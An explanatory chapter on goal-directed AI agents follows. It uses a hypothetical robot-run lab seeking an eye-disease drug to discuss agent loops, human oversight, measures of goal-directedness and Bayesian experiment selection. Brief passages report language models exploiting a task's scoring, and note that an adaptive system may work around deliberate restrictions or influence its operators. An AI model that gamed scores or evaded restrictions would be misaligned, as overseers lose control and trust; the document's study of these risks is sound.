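# Goal-directed AI systems that act in the world, and the case of AI that designs experiments to find a cure

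## From answering a question to pursuing an outcome

A goal-directed AI system, or agent, chooses actions for their likely outcomes. A question-answering system returns an answer and leaves any action to the person who asked. Most people still use AI for answers, but developers are increasingly building systems that act. Armitage (2026), in *Agentic AI in biomedical research*, describes this as a shift from "What can you tell me?" to "What can you do for me?"

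This shift is easy to observe in science because an experiment is an action with a measurable result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states that laboratories offer some of the clearest cases of AI agents affecting the physical world, since they already have instruments, written protocols and experts to compare the agents against.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to find an existing drug that slows an eye disease in which cells at the back of the eye gradually die. An existing drug could save years because regulators have already judged it safe enough for some other illness. What happens next depends on what she has connected to the AI.

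### An answer on a page

In the simplest case she has only a chatbot. It is built around an AI model, a program that takes an input and produces a prediction, a classification or new content. Programmers train a modern model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. When the model's output is wrong, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. A large language model is trained this way on an enormous quantity of text, so it can write, translate and summarise. For the leading models, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts.

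A model is only part of a system. Developers put other software around it, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Every version of the eye-disease story could use the same language model and differ only in the software around it.

In a page-long reply, the chatbot lists four approved drugs, explains how each might protect the cells, suggests a dose for testing and recommends one drug to start with. It does nothing more after sending the reply.

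The page may be wrong, because language models sometimes make false statements with confidence or cite sources that do not exist, a fault called hallucination. The researcher can look up the papers, ask a colleague or throw the page away. But she may do none of these things, since people tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. A wrong answer can therefore still lead to harm, but only if she decides to act on it.

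### Proposals that people carry out

Someone has to test the drugs in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids, chemicals and living cells, and this work is slow. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes how testing new molecules has typically meant many hours of mixing hundreds of solutions by hand and pipetting them into dishes.

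The researcher now gives her AI system some tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request, which other software then executes. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, distinguishes tools that gather information, such as reading an email, from tools that cause side effects, such as making a bank transfer. The researcher's tools only gather information. They let the system search the medical literature, look up approved drugs in a database and run a program that estimates how well a drug molecule fits a particular protein.

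It uses these to plan an experiment. The plan is to grow the eye cells in dishes, add a chemical that kills about half of them within three days, treat them with twelve drugs at three doses each, and count the survivors. Two technicians prepare the thirty-six dishes, along with some that get no drug, and type in the results. Two drugs look promising, so the system proposes a second round to test them at more closely spaced doses, and the technicians start on it.

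People still do all the physical work here and can refuse any proposal. This is human review, in which a person checks a plan, an action or a result and can stop or change it. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds such systems, told Armitage that experts must verify AI-driven discoveries and that agents' findings need testing in a real laboratory.

However, the choice of what to do next has begun to shift to the system. If the technicians carry out every proposal without thinking about it, the system is in effect choosing the experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can turn a question-answering system into an agent this way, by asking it what to do to reach a goal and telling it the result of each action. The paper calls the actions open to a system its affordances. Even an AI confined to a sealed-off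 computer has some, because it can influence the people who operate it.

### Experiments with nobody in between

In the last version, the researcher connects the system to robots and gives it the goal of finding an approved drug that keeps at least 80% of the cells alive for three days. In untreated dishes, about half survive that long. She also supplies a collection of 2,000 approved drugs and a budget.

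The system now runs in an agent loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and then repeating. The model does the planning. A program around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. At each turn the model either requests another action or decides that the task is complete. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he thinks engineers have largely settled on.

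For Reid and colleagues, this loop separates an agent from a single prompt to a language model. The loop need not involve a language model, since chess engines and self-driving cars have loops too. They use words like "plans" to mean that the system produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They do not claim that the system understands anything as a human would.

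Building a loop around a language model is easy, but the model has to be good at using it. Much of that skill comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The score may reflect which of two answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers have used automatic checks heavily to improve how models make multi-step plans and use tools. This is one reason agents advanced fastest in software, where mistakes show up quickly.

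For the eye disease, each round begins with the system picking 96 combinations of drug and dose. Robots add them to 96 small wells of cells, a camera counts the living cells after three days, and software sends the counts back to the model, which picks the next 96. The system runs ten rounds a month, or 960 tests, and continues until some drug reaches 80% or the budget runs out.

In a closed-loop laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results go back to the software without a person in between. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes these from robotic laboratories, which automate operations that people have fixed in advance and do not use observations to select later experiments. The idea of a self-driving laboratory is older than language models, which have mainly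 added a flexible way to give instructions, draw on published knowledge and put plans together.

OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks have shown that an AI model working with a robot-run laboratory can design and iterate on real biology experiments, as Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports. Zou's other claim to Armitage in July 2026, that agents cannot work in the physical world yet, is therefore too sweeping. Ginkgo's founders still want human scientists to oversee the robots, according to WNYC's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*.

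### Who chooses the next step

The researcher decides everything that follows the chatbot's answer. She shares the choice with the system that proposes experiments, and hands it over to the closed-loop system once she has set the target and the budget. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, offer a way to grade this. Their scale depends on which feedback loops a system can complete without a compulsory human decision:

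L = 1 + C_comp + C_phys + C_sci

Each C is 1 if the system closes the corresponding loop and 0 otherwise. The computational loop (C_comp) closes when results from software tools change a scientifically important decision, such as which drug to pursue. The physical loop (C_phys) also requires the system to run a real experiment and take the result into account. The scientific loop (C_sci) requires it to choose new questions based on the evidence so far. Each loop counts only if the ones before it are closed, and a single required approval inside a loop sets its C to 0.

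The chatbot is at level 1. The proposing system reaches level 2 if it re-ranks its drugs using its own computer tests before anyone sees the list. The laboratory rounds do not raise its level further, because nothing happens in them until people act. The closed-loop system is at level 3. To reach level 4, it would have to control its own research agenda, for example by deciding to spend the next year on a different eye disease. Li and colleagues found no system that had demonstrated that kind of control.

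A technician who watches the robots all day with a hand near the emergency stop does not lower the system's level on the scale, since the system could carry on without her. That makes sense for a measure of what a system can do alone, but it leaves out how often somebody checks on it.

### How long before a person looks

The researcher reads the chatbot's one answer before anything else happens. With the proposing system, people see every round of dishes. The closed-loop system might finish all ten rounds before she opens the results.

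Data from outside the laboratory suggest that this gap tends to widen as work gets harder. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined how customers use the company's Claude models as agents. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of the agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, in Anthropic's view, is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users of its coding agent approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably replaced one kind of supervision with another.

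Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. This is less reassuring for laboratory work than it looks, because Claude itself classified the actions. Nearly half of them were also in software engineering, where it is often possible to restore an earlier version of a file, while a laboratory can't revive cells killed by a wrong dose.

Humans can keep a check on the system without approving every step. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), researchers approve a whole campaign of measurements and its limits in advance. The agent then selects measurements within those limits, which it cannot change. It has no direct access to the instrument, and laboratory software validates and logs each request. For the eye disease, the researcher might fix the list of drugs, the highest dose and the number of plates, and let the system choose experiments within those limits.

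How much checking is enough also depends on how expensive a failure would be. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) describes full autonomy as a goal for chemistry or microscopy laboratories that own their equipment. It rejects full autonomy as an unacceptable risk at national facilities shared by many research groups, because failures there are expensive and every group's experiment is different.

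### Where an error ends up

Suppose the system writes 10 millimolar instead of 10 micromolar, a concentration a thousand times too high. The chatbot's answer would contain a wrong word, but a technician following the proposing system's plan would have to measure out a thousand times the usual amount of the drug, and may well stop to ask why.

In the closed-loop laboratory, a robot dispenses the mistaken dose unless somebody has set a limit that blocks it. The cells die and the camera counts them correctly, so the model receives a result that makes the drug look poisonous. It may then drop that drug and several similar ones from the next round. By then the error has used up cells and entered the data. Li and colleagues describe how a mistake in text can lead to an invalid calculation, an expensive simulation or a physical experiment, and *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with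 socialized artificial intelligence* adds that a single false observation can distort later decisions.

Small error rates also add up over a long run. If each step has a 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a run of 10 steps has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance.

This arithmetic slightly understates agents' reliability, because a loop can correct mistakes as well as spread them. A system that sees every cell in a row of wells die might repeat the test at a lower dose and discover the problem. But it might not if the result looks like a finding rather than an error, and toxicity is an ordinary finding in drug testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more general point that agents' failures can do harm directly, with fewer chances for a person to step in.

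The eye-disease case raises three questions. What makes a system goal-directed, if the same language model can both answer a question and run a laboratory? What have such systems done in science so far, and how much of the work did people still do for them? And what can go wrong when few people check them? The researcher asked for a drug that slows a disease, but the target she gave the robots was living cells in a dish.

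## What makes a system goal-directed

The system that runs the robots may contain the same language model as the chatbot that listed four drugs. If only one of them is goal-directed, the difference must lie partly outside the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to identify this difference, and they sometimes give different answers for the same machine.

The word "agent" doesn't help much, because people use it for so many things. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes two computer scientists who warned in 1995 that the word might become a "noise term". Anthropic uses it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. The software company LangChain uses it for any program in which a language model decides which step comes next. The news site VentureBeat has defined agents as software that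 can reason and carry out business tasks.

Bent proposes that a system should count as an agent only if it changes its environment in lasting ways, pursues objectives over several steps, and keeps track of the situation between interactions. A basic chatbot would not qualify. This definition would make the term clearer, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a system is pursuing an objective.

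### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means assuming that it has beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them.

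Someone playing against a chess program can't trace the millions of calculations behind each move, but she can predict that the program will take an undefended queen by assuming that it "wants" to win. This method doesn't require knowing how a system works internally, and it applies in the same way to people, animals and software. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if usefulness is the criterion for agency, then the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is good evidence that they really are agents, and that talk of their goals is more than a convenient fiction.

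One difficulty is that the usefulness of assuming a system has goals depends on the observer. A being that could work out every human movement from physics would gain nothing by assuming that humans have goals. Another is that a prediction based on goals can come true by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as it would if it wanted to stop the water.

A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay about Dennett's book, also raised a difficulty specific to AI safety. Arguments about AI risk usually include the claim that a system will behave in new ways once people deploy it. Even if a goal has predicted the system's behaviour so far, that does not explain why it would keep doing so in new conditions.

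### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock in a pipe, which is not an agent because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, which swaps the two chances, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, Kenton and colleagues count this as evidence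 of a goal, because the mouse has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve, whereas a mouse that keeps going right may only have a habit.

They turn this idea into an algorithm. An experimenter changes one feature of the environment at a time, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and records whether the mouse's decision rule also changes. Given enough of these experiments and certain assumptions, the algorithm identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

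The test rules out accidents like the rock, but it is demanding, because somebody must be able to change the effects of the system's actions and the system needs some way of finding out about the change. The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If a householder replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Once training ends, the program behaves as before even if the effects of its actions change, but the training process would have produced a different program if the effects had been different during training.

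Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because it shows that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on people's choices, because they can draw its boundary in several places and describe its goal in several ways.

### A measure in bits

MacDermott and colleagues quantified Dennett's idea. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

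Imagine that a laboratory system must choose between two drugs for its next test, and that one choice clearly serves its goal better. An observer who assumes random choice gives each drug a probability of one half. An observer who assumes the goal can give the better drug a higher probability. The right probability depends on how competent the system is, so the method tries every level of competence, from always picking the worse drug to always picking the better one, and keeps the level that predicts best. With two actions, the score in bits comes to

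G = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of choices that serve the goal. One bit is the information in a single toss of a fair coin.

| How often the system takes the goal-serving action | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | 1 − 0.26 − 0.46 | about 0.28 bits |
| Half the time, at random | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 bits |

The score is best understood as an amount of evidence. Ten perfect choices between two options give 10 bits, and a system choosing at random would match that only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Ten choices at 80% accuracy give only 2.8 bits. With more than two options, each choice can provide more evidence, up to 5 bits if only one of 32 options is best.

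A system that always picks the worse drug also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they note that a minus sign could distinguish failure from success.

The researchers tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a corner of a small grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower it scored. The score also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because many other ways of moving would also have succeeded. In the eye-disease case, finding a drug that meets the 80% target would be weak evidence of a goal if half of the 2,000 drugs met it.

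When nobody knows what the goal might be, the method can search through many candidate goals and report the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. Someone still has to choose which outcomes to look at. If the outcome is the system's own actions, any fixed pattern of behaviour gets the maximum score, because there is always some imaginary goal that it serves perfectly. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A low score can also be misleading, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

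In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that there can be no objective measure of goal-directedness. Their main objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some broader than others. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They also point out that the calculation becomes unmanageable when several agents respond to one another, as two mice racing for the same cheese would. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

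The eye-disease system has the same ambiguity. Its choices might fit the goal of keeping cells alive and the goal of getting a high number from the camera equally well, until the two goals require different choices. A score that depends on the description can still be useful for comparing two systems under the same description.

### Ability and effort in language models

A system can also score badly because it is not good enough at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from goal-directedness, which they define as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

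GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the model's abilities − random performance)

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it made full use of its abilities, however weak they are. For example, if random choices produce a 15 cm tower and a model has the skills to build a 17 cm one, it scores 0.5 for building a 16 cm tower.

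The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic three to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings had a random error of about 10%, so it needed several for a good estimate. In other tasks, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build those towers while one action in five failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. To measure each model's capability, the researchers had it do each part of the job separately. They then simulated how well it would have done on the full task if it had performed each part as well as it did separately.

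Most of the models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and every one of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still much worse than its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait of each model. A laboratory system with the same weakness might test each drug once and pick the wrong one, even though it could handle noisy results.

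Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all eight. They also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies. A model may have stopped measuring early because its training rewarded short answers, in which case a second goal was competing with the first.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move one square at a time across a grid to a target. Its moves got worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked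 the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

A wrong move can still serve a goal if the system is mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small programs to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is only suggestive because, with just four possible moves, some matches would happen by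 chance, and simple changes to the model's internal activity did not reliably change what it did.

All these tests concern goals stated in the model's prompt. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "explicit agency" for the drive a system gets from a loop that tells it to continue until the task is done, and "implicit agency" for unintended drives a model picks up in training. LawZero is a research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

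Evidence about models' own goals is harder to interpret. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a gap between the preferences language models express and what they act to obtain. The gap appeared across a range of recent models, but the study left out the newest frontier models because of their cost. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), five models chose their own goals in a learning task. Some exploited the scoring and others performed poorly throughout, while people typically learned broadly and made steady progress.

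### Goals, affordances and intelligence

A system can have a very strong goal and still be harmless if it is able to do almost nothing. For this reason LawZero treats goal-directedness as one of three components of agency, alongside affordances and intelligence. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe each as a matter of degree:

- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it.
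- **Affordances**, or possible actions, can be few or many. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason, and to do so efficiently.

Under Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, even a program that sorts images of cells into living and dead can be goal-directed. If its training rewards only accurate probabilities, they would say it has no goal, since its outputs simply follow from the evidence. If the developers penalize mistakes about dead cells twice as heavily, the program acquires a preference. By Kenton and colleagues' test, it would probably still not be goal-directed, because the finished program would sort the images the same way whatever effects its output had.

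On this account, a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goal of its own. Developers can give it one through further training or through the software around it. Bengio and colleagues note that even without further training, the software can put a goal into the prompt at every step, and the model will continue with what a person pursuing that goal would probably have written.

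Bengio and colleagues also claim that a system needs all three components to pose the loss-of-control dangers they worry about, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. LawZero has a stake in this claim because it is building Scientist AI, which is meant to be highly intelligent without having goals. The components are not fully independent, since the paper says that skills like persuasion and hacking open up a richer set of actions. A more intelligent system might therefore gain affordances that nobody deliberately gave it.

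*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) divides agency differently, proposing dimensions meant to be independent of intelligence: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how long it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. These may be easier for a regulator to check than intelligence, since they show up in a record of what the system did.

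### Five systems compared

The table applies three of these definitions to a thermostat, a chess program, a language model in two settings, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape.

| System | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Goal, affordances and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
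| Thermostat | A little | No, unless its designers count as part of it | A set temperature, one switch, almost no intelligence |
| Chess program | Very much | Yes if it works out moves from the rules; no if it relies on fixed habits | A strong goal, chess moves only, narrow intelligence |
| AlphaFold | Hardly | No | No goal, one kind of output, high but narrow intelligence |
| Language model answering one question | To some extent | Only if the question describes the new effects | Some preferences from training, one message, broad intelligence |
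| The same model in an agent loop | Very much | Often, because it sees the results | A goal from its instructions, many actions, broad intelligence |

The thermostat illustrates a weakness in MacDermott and colleagues' measure. A thermostat has two actions and always takes the one that moves the room toward its set temperature, so it scores a full bit per decision, the same as a mouse that always gets the cheese. The score measures how well a goal predicts a system's choices, but not whether the system could cope with a change in its environment, such as a different heater.

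Two chess programs can look equally goal-directed in an ordinary game but respond differently to a change in what counts as winning. Suppose somebody edited each program's rules so that losing every piece counted as a win. A program that searches through possible moves would play differently. A trained network that picks moves without searching would keep playing ordinary chess until someone retrained it.

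AlphaFold is very capable, and biologists use its predictions to decide what to do next. But it would predict the same shape for the same protein even if they all started doing the opposite of what it seemed to recommend. Its developers trained it to be accurate, so the process that made it was goal-directed, but the finished program gives an answer and stops.

The language model is the most informative case because the same model is part of a goal-directed system in one setup and not in the other. Suppose somebody accidentally swaps two racks in the laboratory, so that the robot dispenses drug B whenever the system requests drug A. The chatbot's page of advice can't change, since it receives no results. In the loop, the model receives results showing that requests for drug A now keep more cells alive, and it requests drug A more often. It adapts to the new effects of its actions, even without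 detecting the swap. It therefore makes more sense to call the whole system goal-directed than the model inside it.

### Whether a machine can be an agent at all

Some scholars think that even the system in the loop is only a tool. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI is "not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, replies that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on itself. She argues that machines can't currently do these things, so AI is an advanced tool whose purposes are those of the people using it. She also worries that talk of machine agency transfers agency from people to machines, or in practice to whoever designs and controls them.

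The standard conception of agency in philosophy gives her some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it explains action in terms of intention, although beings incapable of intentional action seem to show genuine agency too. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the stronger objection that a language model doesn't choose its words, but picks them at random from the likely ones, using probabilities learned from data. Keshet adds that any meaning in those words comes from people, and that the model is not committed to what they say. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentions or forms of agency that people attribute to them.

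Dennett's followers would answer that successful prediction is itself evidence of intention, so the two sides disagree about what an intention is, which no experiment on blocks or grids will settle. Much of the disagreement about AI may also come from using "agency" in two senses. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition on the work of Kenton and colleagues, observes that AI researchers apply much looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans.

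Arguments about risk can use the looser sense. If a closed-loop laboratory dispenses a thousand times the right dose, the cells die whether or not anything in the system intended it. Bengio and colleagues say that the AI systems in their scenarios are trying to achieve goals, without malice towards people. Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, and a system could pursue an outcome very effectively without being responsible for it. Margaryan's concern about people still matters, because the researcher and the laboratory connected the robots and set the target, and they would have to answer for the dose.

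The looser sense still requires more than a record of past behaviour, as the commenter on Dennett pointed out. A system that has always chosen the better of two drugs may be following a habit that fails in unfamiliar conditions. A system that adapts when the effects of its actions change is more useful, because it can work around a broken robot or a bad batch of cells. It may also work around a deliberate restriction, even without intentions in Margaryan's sense.

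## How a machine chooses the next experiment

The closed-loop eye laboratory can run 960 tests a month. At that rate, testing all 2,000 approved drugs at three doses each would take more than six months, and testing every pair of drugs at a single dose would take over 170 years. The software therefore needs a way to decide which tests are worth running.

Statisticians had methods for choosing experiments long before language models existed. Bayesian experimental design picks the test expected to yield the most information. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best result and gathers information only to help find it. More recently, researchers have tried asking a language model what to test next.

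### Putting a number on what a test would teach

According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1956 how to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. The method starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each.

Suppose the researcher wants to know why the chemical in her dishes kills the cells. It might flood them with calcium, or it might cut off their energy supply. She has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so she gives each a probability of 0.5.

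She then works out what each hypothesis predicts. Experiment X tests a drug that stops calcium from entering cells, and it succeeds if at least 80% of the cells survive. Its chance of success is 0.9 if calcium is killing the cells and 0.1 if the energy supply is the problem. Experiment Y tests a drug that makes cells a little hardier whatever is harming them. Its chance of success is 0.6 under the calcium hypothesis and 0.5 under the energy hypothesis.

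Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities after a result. If 100 laboratories ran experiment X and calcium were the killer in 50 of them, the drug would succeed in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. Since 45 of the 50 successes come from laboratories where calcium is the killer, a success should raise the probability of the calcium hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. A failure should lower it to 0.1. Experiment Y barely changes the probability, with a success raising it to 0.55 and a failure lowering it to 0.44.

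The last ingredient is a measure of uncertainty, called entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one hypothesis is certain. With two hypotheses, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

*CO-BED* (2023) defines an experiment's expected information gain as the drop in entropy it should produce on average:

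EIG(x) = H(before) − Σ P(y | x) × H(after y)

Here x is the experiment, y is a possible result, and the sum runs over all possible results. The expected information gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the experiment, with each result weighted by how likely it is.

| | Experiment X | Experiment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if calcium is the killer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
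| Chance of success if energy is the problem | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty now | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty afterwards | 0.47 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.007 bits |

The researcher can do all of this before starting any lab work. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that because nobody yet knows the real result, the software simulates possible results and picks the experiment with the highest average gain. The calculation only produces a ranking, which a question-answering system could return. Bengio and colleagues argue that science therefore doesn't need reinforcement learning agents to design experiments.

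With more hypotheses, the steps are the same but require much more computation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) applied an approximate version to simulated chemical reactions, each with one of 20 known mechanisms. After each experiment, the software fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and drew up 100 possible next experiments. For each of these, it simulated the result as if each mechanism were the true one and calculated how much that result would narrow down the possible mechanisms. It then ran the experiment with the highest score. To keep the computation manageable, it treated its best estimates of the reaction rates as exact.

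### Learning or succeeding

The researcher should learn about 73 times as much from experiment X as from Y, but Y is more likely to succeed. A system picks X if its goal is knowledge and Y if its goal is success. Lindley's wider theory allows for both goals. It treats information as the natural measure of an experiment's value when the goal is to learn, but other goals need other measures.

The answer can change if there is more than one test to run. Suppose the system can run two tests and aims for as many successes as possible. If it starts with X and succeeds, a second run of X has an 82% chance of success. If X fails, it can switch to Y. This plan averages 1.17 successes, compared with 1.10 for running Y twice, so even a system that only counts successes can do better by learning first.

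However, the researcher told her robots to stop at the first drug that reaches 80%. A system that needs only one success in two tests should run Y both times, which gives it about an 80% chance of success, compared with 76% if it starts with X. If Y works, the system has met its target but has almost no evidence about why the cells were dying.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation balances learning about the options against getting good results when there are many options and each test is expensive. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A statistical model, called the surrogate, uses the results so far to predict the outcome of every untested experiment and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule called an acquisition function scores each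 experiment from its predicted outcome and uncertainty. The laboratory runs the experiments with the highest scores, and the new results update the surrogate's predictions.

One common rule is the upper confidence bound:

score = μ + √β × σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, used β = 4, which means adding twice the uncertainty to the prediction. Applied to three drugs with invented numbers, the rule gives:

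| Drug | Predicted cell survival (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3 | 76 |
| B | 62% | 10 | 82 |
| C | 40% | 12 | 64 |

The laboratory tests drug B because it has the best chance of working very well. Suppose only 58% of the cells survive. The surrogate's predictions for B and similar drugs fall and become much more certain. B's score drops to about 62, so the laboratory tests A next.

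If β were 0, the rule would choose A straight away and might never test B. A system designed only to learn how well every drug works would test C, because the prediction for C is the most uncertain. Bayesian optimisation does not test C, because even a better result than predicted would probably not make it the best drug. Another popular rule, expected improvement, estimates the average amount by which a drug would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero.

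### Asking a language model

A language model can choose the next experiment without a surrogate or a list of probabilities. It receives a description of the problem and the results so far, writes out some reasoning and names the experiment. It may have learned from its training text that a certain drug blocks calcium, which an optimiser would have to discover from data. But nothing guarantees that new results will change its conclusions according to Bayes' rule, or change them at all.

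Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found a case in which experimental results seemed to make no difference to how well an AI agent chose experiments. In each of five rounds, the agent chose 128 genes to switch off, looking for those that affected a particular cell behaviour. In one version, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene came with another gene's outcome. On one dataset, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 78.8 relevant genes with the true results and 79.4 with the shuffled ones. It probably chose genes using prior knowledge rather than the results. In nine of ten comparisons, standard statistical methods found more genes than agents using two smaller models.

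MacKnight and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They gave language models and Bayesian optimisation 20 attempts each to find good conditions for chemical reactions. The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on all five datasets with a single objective. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, which required a trade-off between a wanted product and an unwanted one. These tasks suited language models because they involved choosing from lists of named ingredients, mostly in well-studied reactions. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous quantities and unfamiliar chemistry.

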